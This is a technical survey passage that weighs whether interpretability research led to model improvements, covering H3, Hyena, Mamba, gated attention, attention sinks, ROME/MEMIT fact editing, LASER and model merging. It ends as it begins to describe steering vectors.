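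Attention is expensive on long texts because it compares every pair of tokens, and a model that is generating text also has to keep the keys and values of everything it has read. State-space models avoid this by carrying forward a state of fixed size. At each token u, they update the state x and compute an output y:

x_i = A·x_(i−1) + B·u_i

y_i = C·x_i + D·u_i

A, B, C and D are learned matrices. These models were fast in principle, but they predicted text worse than Transformers did.

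In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used the work on induction heads to investigate why state-space models did worse than attention. They trained small models on two artificial tasks. In the induction task, the model sees a marker followed by a token, and has to produce that token when the marker appears again. In associative recall, it sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and has to answer "2". Attention scored 100% on both tasks. Of two earlier state-space designs, S4D scored 36% on induction and 86% on recall, and Gated State Spaces (GSS) scored 7% and 78%. Guessing gives 5% on the induction task.

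Fu's team concluded that the older designs could not reliably remember a token that followed a particular event, or compare tokens across the text. They built a layer called H3 to do both. Like attention, it computes a query Q, a key K and a value V, and combines them as

Q × Long(Short(K) × V)

"Short" is a state-space model that holds the last few tokens exactly, and "Long" is one that can hold information for the rest of the text. In the example, when the layer processes "2", the short memory still contains "a". Multiplying the two stores "2" in the long memory because "a" came just before it. When "a" appears again, multiplying by Q releases "2". These steps are close to those of the two attention heads, but the layer never compares every pair of tokens. H3 scored 100% on the induction task and 99.8% on recall.

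Fu's team then trained models of about 125 million weights on 50 billion tokens of web text. They reported perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | 3.21 |
| GSS | 24.0 | 3.18 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 3.04 |
| Transformer | 20.6 | 3.03 |
| GSS with two attention layers | 19.8 | 2.99 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 | 2.98 |

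H3 nearly matched the Transformer, and a hybrid of H3 with two attention layers did better than the Transformer. But most of the hybrid's advantage came from mixing the two kinds of layer, since the older GSS design did almost as well with the same two attention layers. Other researchers had already proposed combining GSS with attention.

The corrected scaling formula roughly converts these differences into compute, although it was fitted to different text. A Transformer of this size would need about 23% more compute to match the H3 hybrid. The H3 hybrid's advantage over the GSS hybrid is equivalent to only about 4% more compute.

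Fu's team also trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion weights. The largest had a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, against 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a Transformer of the same size. This comparison is weaker because they didn't train GPT-Neo themselves. At 1.3 billion weights, the hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a Transformer.

### Hyena and a harder test

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach, using test tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". Its Hyena layer alternates between a long convolution, which mixes tokens according to how far apart they are, and multiplying the result by numbers computed from the text. Both steps take little compute. At 335 million weights, Hyena matched a Transformer's perplexity without attention layers and with 20% fewer arithmetic operations, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25.

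That gain disappeared when other researchers used a better Transformer. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models on the same text, and their Transformer had newer refinements such as rotary position encoding. At about 360 million weights, Hyena still used 19% fewer operations, but its perplexity was worse, at 10.07 compared with 9.44 for the Transformer. By the same rough conversion as before, shrinking the Transformer until its perplexity matched Hyena's would have cut its operations by about 30%.

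Arora's team found that 6.4% of tokens accounted for 82% of the average gap between Transformers and competing designs. These tokens, such as the second "Lovelace", complete a word pair that appeared earlier in the passage but is rare in the training data. Hyena's perplexity on them was 3.83, almost double the Transformer's 1.98, while the two models were nearly equal on the remaining tokens. A Transformer with 70 million weights did better on the word-pair tokens than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

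Hyena and H3 had passed the recall test because it was too easy. Each passage had one question, always in the same place, and there were fewer than 50 possible tokens. Real text requires many recalls at varying distances, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. The team found the models' weakness at recall by comparing predictions token by token, without examining the networks' activations. Their convolutional model did better than the Transformer after they added an input-dependent step, such as attention at repeated token pairs, to fewer than 10% of its layers.

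### Mamba, Based and the limits of a fixed memory

*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) changed the state-space model itself. Earlier versions used the same matrices for every token, so they could not store a name and skip the filler around it. Mamba computes the matrices B and C and a step size from each token, and these control how much of that token the model keeps. Gu and Dao motivated this change with the induction task and a related copying task. Mamba solved the induction task even on sequences of more than a million tokens.

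They reported that a Mamba model with three billion weights performed as well as models twice its size from Pythia, an older family of Transformers. In *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) compared Mamba with a more modern Transformer and with their own design, Based. Based combines exact attention over a short window, such as the last 64 tokens, with an approximation that takes less computation and covers the whole text. All three models had about 1.3 billion weights and trained on the same 10 billion tokens.

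| Model | Perplexity | Accuracy at extracting facts from documents | Tokens generated per millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 7.26 | 73% | 1.0 |
| Based | 7.43 | 24% | 24.3 |
| Mamba | 7.48 | 13% | 25.7 |

The newer designs were slightly worse than the Transformer at predicting text and far worse at finding facts in it. They are faster, but how much faster depends heavily on the set-up. In a comparison at 360 million weights, Based generated text only twice as fast as the Transformer. H3, tested only at that smaller size, had a perplexity of 10.60, compared with 8.39 for the Transformer, and extracted fewer than 1% of the facts.

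A better layer design can't remove this weakness completely. Arora and colleagues proved that any model that reads text in order needs a state that grows in proportion to the number of pairs it may have to recall. A fixed-size state eventually runs out of room, however well the model filters what it stores.

This research has therefore survived in hybrids. In September 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3-Next, an open model in which three out of four attention layers use a linear-attention design that builds on Mamba's successor. IBM's Granite 4.0 models from the same autumn use mostly Mamba-2 layers. MiniMax used a hybrid for its M1 model but returned to full attention for M2. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the designs of their best models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models are hybrids. H3 and Hyena have mostly served as steps towards later designs.

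### Whether these designs needed induction heads

Some AI safety researchers worry that interpretability helps companies build stronger models, and they saw H3 as the first real example. Fu's team and Poli's team both credit research on induction heads with guiding their designs, which partly supports this view. Others replied that no interpretability result had yet led to a major advance that would not have happened without it. They also argued that a paper introducing a technique is poor evidence that the technique works, and that most replacements for attention that need less compute have performed worse than hoped.

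Later comparisons support the sceptics' doubts about how well H3 and Hyena work. The history of the associative recall test also weakens the claim that the designs depended on research into induction heads. Arora and colleagues trace associative recall to research on memory from 1969 and 1982, and Fu's team took their version from a 2016 paper on neural networks, so anyone comparing attention with a fixed memory could have used it. The research on induction heads did give Fu's team a reason to expect that a toy recall task would matter for real language, which probably saved time.

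Mamba's selection mechanism has an older precedent in the input-dependent gates that LSTMs have used since 1997, a connection Gu and Dao make themselves. They also note that earlier researchers had tried special cases of the mechanism. The main obstacle was speed, because a state-space model can't use fast convolutions if its matrices change with every token. Gu and Dao solved this with an algorithm that keeps the large intermediate state in the chip's fastest memory, the same kind of engineering that made FlashAttention work.

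*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) credits induction heads with "directly influencing" Mamba's design. This is a fair reading of how Mamba's designers, Gu and Dao, describe their motivation. But the paper counts an interpretability result as actionable only if it leads people to do something they would not have done otherwise, and it gives no evidence that the Mamba example meets this standard.

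### Attention sinks and outlier activations

A head's attention weights have to add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. Many heads then put most of their weight on the first token, whose value adds little to the output. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Sinks often occur with a few activations that are hundreds of times larger than the rest.

One remedy changes the formula for the attention weights. Normally a head with match scores s gives token j the weight

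e^(s_j) / Σ e^(s_k)

If four tokens all score −3, softmax gives each a weight of 25%, although none matches well. Adding 1 to the softmax denominator reduces each weight to about 4%, so the head contributes very little. A learned sink term replaces the 1 with a number trained for each head. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, from August 2025, use such a term.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead multiplies each head's output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the current token. Values near 0 can suppress a head's output when it adds nothing useful. The Alibaba team compared more than 30 variants. The results below come from models with 15 billion weights, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token, trained on 400 billion tokens.

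| Variant | Perplexity | Attention on first token | Largest activation, average across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.03 | 47% | 1,053 |
| Separate gate for each head's output | 5.76 | 5% | 94 |
| One gate shared by all heads | 5.80 | 30% | 286 |
| Gate on the values, before attention mixes them | 5.82 | 30% | 125 |
| Gate that can't close below one half | 5.90 | 45% | 892 |

The separate gates also raised the MMLU score from 58.8% to 60.8%. They added 201 million weights, but using the same number of weights for extra attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.95.

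The gain was smaller when the models were the same size. In models with 1.7 billion weights, Qiu's team narrowed other layers to offset the weights added by the gate. The gate lowered perplexity from 6.18 to 6.13 after 3.5 trillion tokens, roughly the gain from 9% more compute by the same conversion as before. It helped much more in a deeper model trained with very large batches, where the ungated model gained little from extra text. It also allowed a learning rate at which the ungated model failed to train.

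The table suggests that removing sinks is not the main reason for the lower perplexity. The gate that can't close gives almost half of the improvement while leaving the sink nearly intact, and the shared gate gives 85% of the improvement while leaving most of the sink. Qiu's team think part of the gain comes from separating two consecutive linear steps, which would otherwise act as a single, more limited one.

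Sinks may matter more for long prompts. On a long-text test, models with and without gates scored about the same at 32,000 tokens. After the team extended both models' context to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 59 and the ungated one 32. The team suspects that the ungated model depends on its sinks and can't adjust them to the new length, but has no rigorous explanation.

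The gate came more from ordinary experiments than from studying sinks. Qiu's team had found that an earlier design, which uses gates to choose among several versions of a head, kept most of its benefit with only one version. They then tested where a gate worked best and used the attention patterns to help explain the result. Alibaba uses the gate in Qwen3-Next. The 2023 paper *Quantizable Transformers* had already introduced a similar gate, based on research into outliers that aimed to make models easier to compress.

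Outliers make compression harder because they set the scale for all the other numbers. Suppose a program stores activations as whole numbers from −127 to 127. If the largest activation is 1,053, each step represents about 8.3, and activations between about −4 and 4 round to zero. If the largest activation is 94, each step represents 0.74.

In 2022 Dettmers and colleagues found that the outliers in large language models' activation vectors are concentrated in a few positions. Their method, LLM.int8(), keeps those positions in 16-bit precision and uses 8 bits for the rest, which roughly halves the memory a model needs with almost no loss in quality. It doesn't make training more efficient, but it lets people run a model on fewer chips. Finding the outliers required looking at activations, though anyone investigating why rounding had ruined a model would probably have looked there.

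Vision Transformers, which treat small patches of an image as tokens, have a similar quirk. In 2023 Darcet and colleagues noticed unusually large activations on a few patches of plain background. The networks seemed to be using these patches as scratch space because they contained little information worth keeping. The researchers added a few blank tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image, and the large activations moved there. This helped most with tasks that depend on information about individual patches, such as locating objects, and made little difference to classifying whole images. Meta uses registers in its DINOv3 vision models from 2025. Of all the cases here, this is the clearest example of an observation inside a network leading to a design used in a leading open model, though the gain was modest.

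### Two older cases from computer vision

Potts traces the record back to 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to show which parts of an image activate a given component. They applied it to AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet image-recognition contest the year before. Some of its first-layer filters responded only to very fine or very coarse patterns, and the next layer showed distortions caused by moving the filters across the image in steps that were too large. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters from 11 pixels wide to 7 and the step from 4 pixels to 2, and the error rate fell by a little under two percentage points.

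The change improved the model, but the comparison was not at equal compute. Halving the step quadruples the number of filter positions, so even with smaller filters the first layer needs about 1.6 times as many operations. The visualisations may have shortened the search, but trial and error could easily have found the same change, because filter width and step size are among the first settings an engineer would vary.

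Interpretability researchers close to Chris Olah, a founder of the field, once named a different case, the study of checkerboard patterns in generated images, as the best candidate for a capability gain. Networks that generate images often left these faint patterns in their output. In 2016 Odena, Dumoulin and Olah traced them to the operation that enlarges the image. If each input pixel contributes to three neighbouring output pixels, and that group shifts by two pixels for the next input pixel, every second output pixel receives two contributions and the others receive one. In two dimensions, this uneven overlap forms a checkerboard.

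Enlarging the image by ordinary interpolation before applying the filters fixes the problem, and image generators such as Stable Diffusion use this method. The change improved pictures, though it was not aimed at any standard benchmark. But the explanation comes from the arithmetic of the operation and would hold for almost any weights, so it provides little evidence of what studying a trained network can achieve.

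### Who gets the credit

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as interpretability. Potts includes nearly any close analysis of how networks learn and behave. He accepts that the work on outliers and sinks was often informal and relied on intuition, but says "it is still interpretability work". He also includes the research that led to better ways of encoding each token's position. If that research includes rotary encoding, interpretability would get credit for the 1.44-fold gain that Gundlach's team measured in a tiny Transformer.

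A narrower definition counts only work that uses the field's own methods, such as tracing a behaviour to particular heads. Sceptics add the counterfactual test. Applied to the cases above, these standards give very different results:

| Case | Close analysis of a network | The field's own methods | Probably wouldn't have come as soon otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| H3 and Hyena | Yes | Yes, for the choice of test | Possibly, but later models overtook both |
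| Mamba's selection | Yes | Partly | Doubtful |
| Gated attention | Yes | No, mainly a search over variants | No |
| Protecting outliers in compression | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| Registers | Yes | Partly | Plausible |
| Zeiler and Fergus's filters | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Checkerboard fix | Only of the operation | No | Plausible |

The last column is a matter of judgement. The broad definition fits most of the cases, but it also covers much of what any good engineer does when a model doesn't work as intended. Cases that meet it therefore can't show whether a company would gain by moving staff from ordinary experiments to interpretability. The narrow definition is more useful for that decision, and under it the record contains no large gain at equal compute.

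A list of model designs that came from interpretability may miss some of the field's influence. Defenders argue that Olah's explanations shaped how many engineers think about networks, much as a good linear algebra textbook improves research without leading to any particular invention. Sceptics doubt that the most important intuitions came from those explanations. Orgad and colleagues think interpretability is already useful in many settings, but concede that many lines of research have no decisive evidence that it beats the alternatives at building better models.

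## Editing a trained model's weights directly

Weight editing is meant to improve a model that has already been trained, whereas a better design helps only models trained later. Researchers work out where the model stores a piece of knowledge, calculate new values for those weights and write them in. The best-known methods change single facts, and they began as a way to test a theory of how Transformers store and recall facts.

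### Finding a fact and overwriting it

Besides attention, each layer of a Transformer has a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's activations by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by another matrix. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the steps that recall facts with a method called causal tracing:

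1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
2. They run the model again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and it will probably get the answer wrong.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one saved activation vector, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward steps mattered much more than attention. The team concluded that feed-forward steps in the middle layers retrieve stored facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies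 the result to the end of the prompt.

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats the last matrix in one feed-forward step as a memory. The matrix W receives a vector k, the key, which represents the subject. It returns v = Wk, the value, which holds the information the layer has stored about that subject. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs a key k* and a new value v*. It gets the key by averaging the matrix's input over 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle". It uses gradient descent to find a value that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing its predictions about what kind of thing the Space Needle is. This search is much like ordinary training, except that it adjusts one vector instead of the weights.

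ROME then changes the matrix as little as possible while making it return v* for k*:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C is the covariance matrix of the keys, which describes the directions that keys usually take. The team estimated it from Wikipedia text.

Suppose that keys and values have only two numbers each. In a value, the first number stands for "Seattle" and the second for "Paris". W has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 2), and the Space Needle's key is (1, 0). Then Wk* = (3, 0), so the model answers "Seattle". The new value should be (0, 3). If C is the identity matrix, the formula becomes

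Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀk*)

The gap between the new and old values is (−3, 3), and k*ᵀk* is 1, so the change has rows (−3, 0) and (3, 0). The new matrix has rows (0, 0) and (3, 2). Multiplying it by the Space Needle's key gives (0, 3), which means "Paris".

A subject whose key is (0, 1) gets the same output as before, because its key is at right angles to the edited one. But a subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) used to get (1.8, 1.6) and now gets (0, 3.4), so its answer has also changed, unintentionally, from Seattle to Paris. With a realistic C, multiplying by C⁻¹ reduces this spillover by shifting the change towards directions that other keys rarely use.

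Meng's team tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false statements they had written for the purpose. An edit succeeded if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. They also tried reworded prompts and checked similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same. These are the results for GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights:

| Method | New answer preferred | Also when reworded | Similar subjects still correct |
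|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Fine-tuning either also changed the model's answers about similar subjects or failed to generalise to other wordings, and ROME largely avoided both problems. Fifteen volunteers also found ROME's text more consistent with the new fact than text from a limited form of fine-tuning, though somewhat less fluent. This was an achievement for a method based on a theory of how the network works internally, but each test changed only one fact.

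### Thousands of edits at once

The sequel, MEMIT, writes many facts together. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, put all the new keys into a matrix K₁ and the gaps between desired and current values into a matrix R. They then calculated the change as

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is the covariance of the old keys multiplied by a number, typically 15,000, that sets how strongly to protect what the layer already stores. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out that ROME produces the exact new value, while MEMIT finds the best compromise between old and new facts. In the two-number example, with the identity matrix as C₀, MEMIT would move the Space Needle's output only halfway, to (1.5, 1.5).

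MEMIT makes up for such shortfalls by spreading each edit over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. Layer 3 gets a sixth of the required change. MEMIT then runs the model again to measure how much change is still needed and gives layer 4 a fifth of that. It continues this way, with a larger fraction at each layer, until layer 8 gets all of the remaining change.

After 10,000 false facts were written into GPT-J at once, the model ranked the new answer above the original 98.9% of the time, or 88.6% when the prompt was reworded. Accuracy on similar subjects fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. ROME, which had to make the same edits one by one, scored almost exactly 50% on all three measures, about what a broken model would score by ranking the two answers at random.

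MEMIT took 7.4 hours to make the edits, compared with 29 minutes for fine-tuning, although its code handled facts one at a time and could be changed to process many in parallel. With fine-tuning, the model learned 99.4% of the new facts but could no longer write fluent text. MEMIT's advantage in this experiment was therefore that it did less damage to the model.

### Whether location predicts success

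ROME's designers used tracing results averaged over many facts to choose which layer to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether tracing also works for individual facts (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*). For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they measured how strongly tracing located the fact at a given layer, then edited it there. If the theory behind ROME were right, edits should have worked best where tracing found the fact.

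Tracing results did not predict how well edits worked. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, yet the edits still worked.

Another of their results shows less than it seems to. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing result raised this to just 94.8%. But ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there were few failures left for tracing to explain. Their experiments with other editing methods, including fine-tuning, and other tasks, such as erasing or reinforcing a fact, are more convincing. There, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, which left plenty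 unexplained, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

Hase's team suggests that an edit can override information stored elsewhere, because each layer adds its output to a running total. Tracing shows which layers carry a fact, but someone editing the model needs to know where a change will have the most effect.

Tracing helped reveal the role of feed-forward steps at the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better on average at that token than at others, so interpretability contributed somewhat to the general approach. But for choosing which layer to edit, trying each one on a few hundred facts would have worked at least as well as tracing. The evidence covers only short English statements and models with up to six billion weights.

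### Consequences that edits miss

Changing a fact should also change whatever follows from it. If the Space Needle is in Paris, it is also in France, and a list of Parisian landmarks could include it. ROME's edits don't carry over to the list because they work in only one direction. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris doesn't affect its answer when someone asks what stands in Paris, and changing that answer takes another edit.

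Portability is a model's ability to reason from an edited fact. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), single ROME edits raised Llama 3.1 8B's portability score from 7 to 17 out of 100, so the model still missed most of the edits' consequences. Llama 2 7B's score fell from 6 to 2. Scores on unrelated facts dropped by more than half in both models. Other studies found only minor side effects from single edits, so the size of that drop probably depends on the test.

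Some edits change how a model responds to a particular prompt more than what it knows, so even rephrasing the prompt can be enough to lose them. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited models to give new answers to questions such as "Who was the architect of Villa Kampen?" and then asked them to complete "The architect of Villa Kampen is". About 70% of the edits that had worked for the question failed for the sentence.

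### Damage that builds up

Facts change, so a useful editing method has to work repeatedly on the same model. Gupta and colleagues used ROME to write each of four random sets of 1,000 false facts into a model, one fact at a time. New edits almost always succeeded until a breaking point, which came after anywhere from 100 to 1,000 edits. Before that point, the model gradually lost earlier edits, and its scores on four ordinary language tasks declined.

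Then a single edit disabled the model, which lost nearly all the facts the researchers had edited in, failed all four tasks and could no longer learn new facts. On average, these disabling edits left the layer about 400 times as far from its original weights as normal edits did. Models edited by fine-tuning lost earlier edits much faster than those edited with ROME, but they declined without a sudden collapse.

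Some of these collapses may have come from a bug in ROME's original code, which calculated the key inconsistently. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared a corrected version with five other methods. They took ordinary questions that each model had answered wrongly, such as whom the photographer Grete Stern had married, and edited in the right answers. When they tested one edit at a time on Llama 2 7B, the six methods had an average success rate of 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier studies.

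The questions were not the main problem, because scores also collapsed on the older collections when Yang's team tested them in the same way. The usual test gives the model two kinds of help that no user could provide:

- It supplies the correct answer token by token and asks only for the next one. Suppose the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". A model that would have gone wrong after "Wilhelm" still gets credit for the rest.
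- It cuts the model off once its answer is as long as the correct one. Without the cut, one edited model repeated Röntgen's full name over and over. Another gave the date of April Fools' Day correctly, then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

The early cut-off made the biggest difference. Letting Llama 3 8B finish its own answers lowered ROME's score from 95% to 48% on bare questions, and from 78% to 56% when the prompt included instructions. Repeating a correct name is less serious than giving a wrong one, and a developer could filter out some of the repetition. But no one can judge whether an edited model is fit to use from a test that hides the repetition.

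The methods did much worse after 1,000 edits in a row. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits in a row, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M (a form of fine-tuning) | 100% | 56.0% | 22.9% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0.0% |
| WISE (stores edits in an added memory) | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% |
| GRACE (stores edits in an added memory) | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% |

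ROME was the best method for a single edit on this model, though FT-M beat it on Llama 2. After 1,000 edits, only FT-M retained a substantial share of the new answers, but the model had lost nearly all its answers to unrelated questions. Giving MEMIT all 1,000 facts at once helped, but no method or batch size reached 30% on Llama 3.

### Protecting what the model already knows

The best answer to this damage is to allow only changes that can't affect existing knowledge. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collected the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀. They then calculated a projection matrix P that strips from any proposed change Δ the parts that would affect those keys:

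(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The changes that leave all the protected outputs the same form the null space of K₀. In the two-number example, suppose the model must keep its output for the key (0, 1), and a new fact has the key (0.6, 0.8). With an identity covariance, ROME would shift the output for (0, 1) by 80% of the change it makes for the new fact. AlphaEdit uses only the first number in the key, so the output for (0, 1) doesn't change. AlphaEdit also protects its own earlier edits, though less strictly, by penalising changes that would disturb them.

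However, if the model also had to keep its output for the key (1, 0), no direction would be left and AlphaEdit could not write the new fact. Real models have more directions, but a key in Llama 3 8B has only 14,336 numbers, and the keys for 100,000 facts probably use every direction at least slightly. Fang's team therefore counts a direction as free if the protected keys hardly use it. This makes the guarantee approximate, and it covers only knowledge that resembles the sample.

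After 2,000 sequential edits with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 98.9% of the edits, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT. Its text stayed about as varied as before, but its accuracy on similar subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. AlphaEdit's advantage depended on the model, since MEMIT already scored 98.6% on the first measure with GPT-J. Yang's team didn't include AlphaEdit in their comparison, so these scores can't be compared directly with the ones from their realistic tests.

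Results from 2026 suggest that protection delays the damage without preventing it. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* found that methods begin to fail at different times but all decline over a long series of edits. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), RoSE, a newer method that outperformed AlphaEdit in short series, fell from an overall score of 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), current methods did far worse after 10,000 sequential edits than when all 10,000 facts were written at once, which still worked. A developer could therefore keep the original model and write the full list of facts into it again whenever the list grows. This avoids the accumulated damage but takes longer each time. The 10,000-fact result also comes from CounterFact, which is not a realistic test.

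Another danger is that the standard checks may miss the damage. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, Anand (2026) edited models 1,000 times with the published settings. In three of five combinations of model and method, the score on the MMLU exam benchmark fell to the level of guessing, yet the usual measures still showed perfect edits and little effect on unrelated facts.

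Anand also found a subtler loss in Qwen2.5 7B. He gave the model documents that contradicted facts he had never edited and measured how strongly it favored its own answer for each fact. After 1,000 cautious edits by LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, its MMLU score was the same to four decimal places. But the preference varied 36% less from fact to fact, which suggests that the model had become worse at distinguishing when to rely on a document over its memory.

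### A new fact is not a new ability

Editing didn't improve scores on any of the general tests in these studies. This isn't surprising, because an editor has to supply the right answer to every question it fixes. "Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer", the paper that introduced MEMIT, says the method doesn't cover mathematical knowledge, reasoning about space and time, or knowing how to carry out a procedure. These are closer to what people mean when they call a new model more capable.

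Editing also adds very little knowledge. Even if 10,000 edits all worked, at ten tokens per fact they would add 100,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Editing may still be useful for correcting a specific mistake without retraining the model. Orgad and colleagues count such repairs among the most actionable results of interpretability research but call them "not yet fully practical".

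### Improving a model by removing weights

LASER is a better candidate for a capability gain, because it doesn't insert answers into the weights. *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) found that removing parts of a trained model's weight matrices can improve its performance. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, and LASER keeps the largest ones in a chosen matrix and drops the rest. For example, a matrix with the rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.1) becomes one with the rows (3, 0) and (0, 0).

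Sharma's team tested LASER on RoBERTa, GPT-J and Llama 2. Most strikingly, GPT-J's accuracy on CounterFact questions rose from about 13% to 24%, with the largest gains on facts that were rare in its training text. LASER seems to have removed patterns that kept the model from giving answers it had already learned.

LASER needs no further training, but it does require a search over layers, matrices and amounts to remove. The team used example questions with known answers to pick the best combination for each task. A fair comparison would give ordinary fine-tuning the same questions and compute. Trimming a matrix for one task may also make the model worse at another, so a gain from LASER is not necessarily a general improvement.

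The gains are weak evidence that trimming would help current models. Llama 2 improved by only about two percentage points on the questions where GPT-J had gained eleven. Newer models of similar size are also trained on far more text, so fewer of their weights are probably redundant. Sharma's team analysed why the trimming worked, but they chose which matrix to trim by measuring scores, not by understanding what the matrix did.

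### Adding and averaging whole models

The weight edits with the best record don't require anyone to find a fact or a mechanism. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the task vector, which is the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning on some task. Adding several of these vectors to the original model can give it several skills at once:

merged weights = original weights + λ₁ × (task vector 1) + λ₂ × (task vector 2) + …

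λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each skill. Suppose a model has only two weights, (1.0, 2.0). Fine-tuning on mathematics changes them to (1.4, 2.0), and fine-tuning the original model on code changes them to (1.0, 1.7). The task vectors are (0.4, 0) and (0, −0.3), so adding both at full strength gives (1.4, 1.7). If the code vector were (−0.4, −0.3) instead, it would cancel the change for mathematics. Such interference is one reason merged models often do worse at each task than a model fine-tuned for it alone. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) treats matching those specialised models as a goal the field has yet to reach.

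Task vectors can also be combined by analogy when a task has little data. A developer can take the vector for a related task and add the difference between two others, which *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) writes as A + (B − C). For example, a developer with few product reviews in Welsh might take the vector for English reviews, add the one for Welsh news and subtract the one for English news.

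Model averaging is simpler still. A developer fine-tunes several copies of one model with different settings, then averages each weight across them. This tends to work because copies with the same starting point usually stay close enough together that the weights between them also work well. In 2022 Wortsman and colleagues averaged fine-tuned versions of a large image model and reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time and slightly better than the best single version. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single version.

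Developers use averaging in released models. Meta averaged models from experiments with different data and settings during the post-training of Llama 3, and Google did something similar for Gemma 2. Neither company has shown how much worse its model would have been without averaging. In Wortsman's experiment, averaging improved on the best single version by only a fraction of a percentage point.

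In evolutionary merging, a program chooses how to mix the models. In 2024 Sakana AI combined a Japanese language model with two English models trained for mathematics. Its program tried many settings, kept those that scored best on practice problems and varied them further. The merged model solved 52% of a set of Japanese mathematics problems, whereas the three original models solved about 10%, 18% and 30%. This is a gain in ability, unlike the higher scores that ROME and MEMIT produce, because nobody supplied the answers to the test problems.

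Merging still isn't a new source of capability on the scale of a larger training run. Other developers had already trained the three models, and each skill was present in at least one of them. An equal-compute comparison would need a single model trained on both Japanese and mathematics. Merging is most useful when the specialised models already exist, since combining them then takes little more than running tests.

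These results are not a success for interpretability either, because developers can add task vectors without knowing what any individual weight does. Ordinary training produces the differences between the models, and developers use test scores to choose which combinations to keep. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* provided its mathematical analysis more than two years after the method appeared, when merged models were already in public use.

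## Steering activations and training on internal signals

Steering vectors resemble task vectors, but researchers usually compute them from activations instead of weights. In the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, the interpretability researcher Atticus Geiger explains the basic method with angry and calm text:

1. Run a set of angry texts and a set of calm ones through the model, and record the activations at one layer.
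2. Average the activations for each set.
3. Subtract the calm average from the angry one to get the steering vector w.
4. While the model writes, replace each activation vector h at that layer with h + αw.

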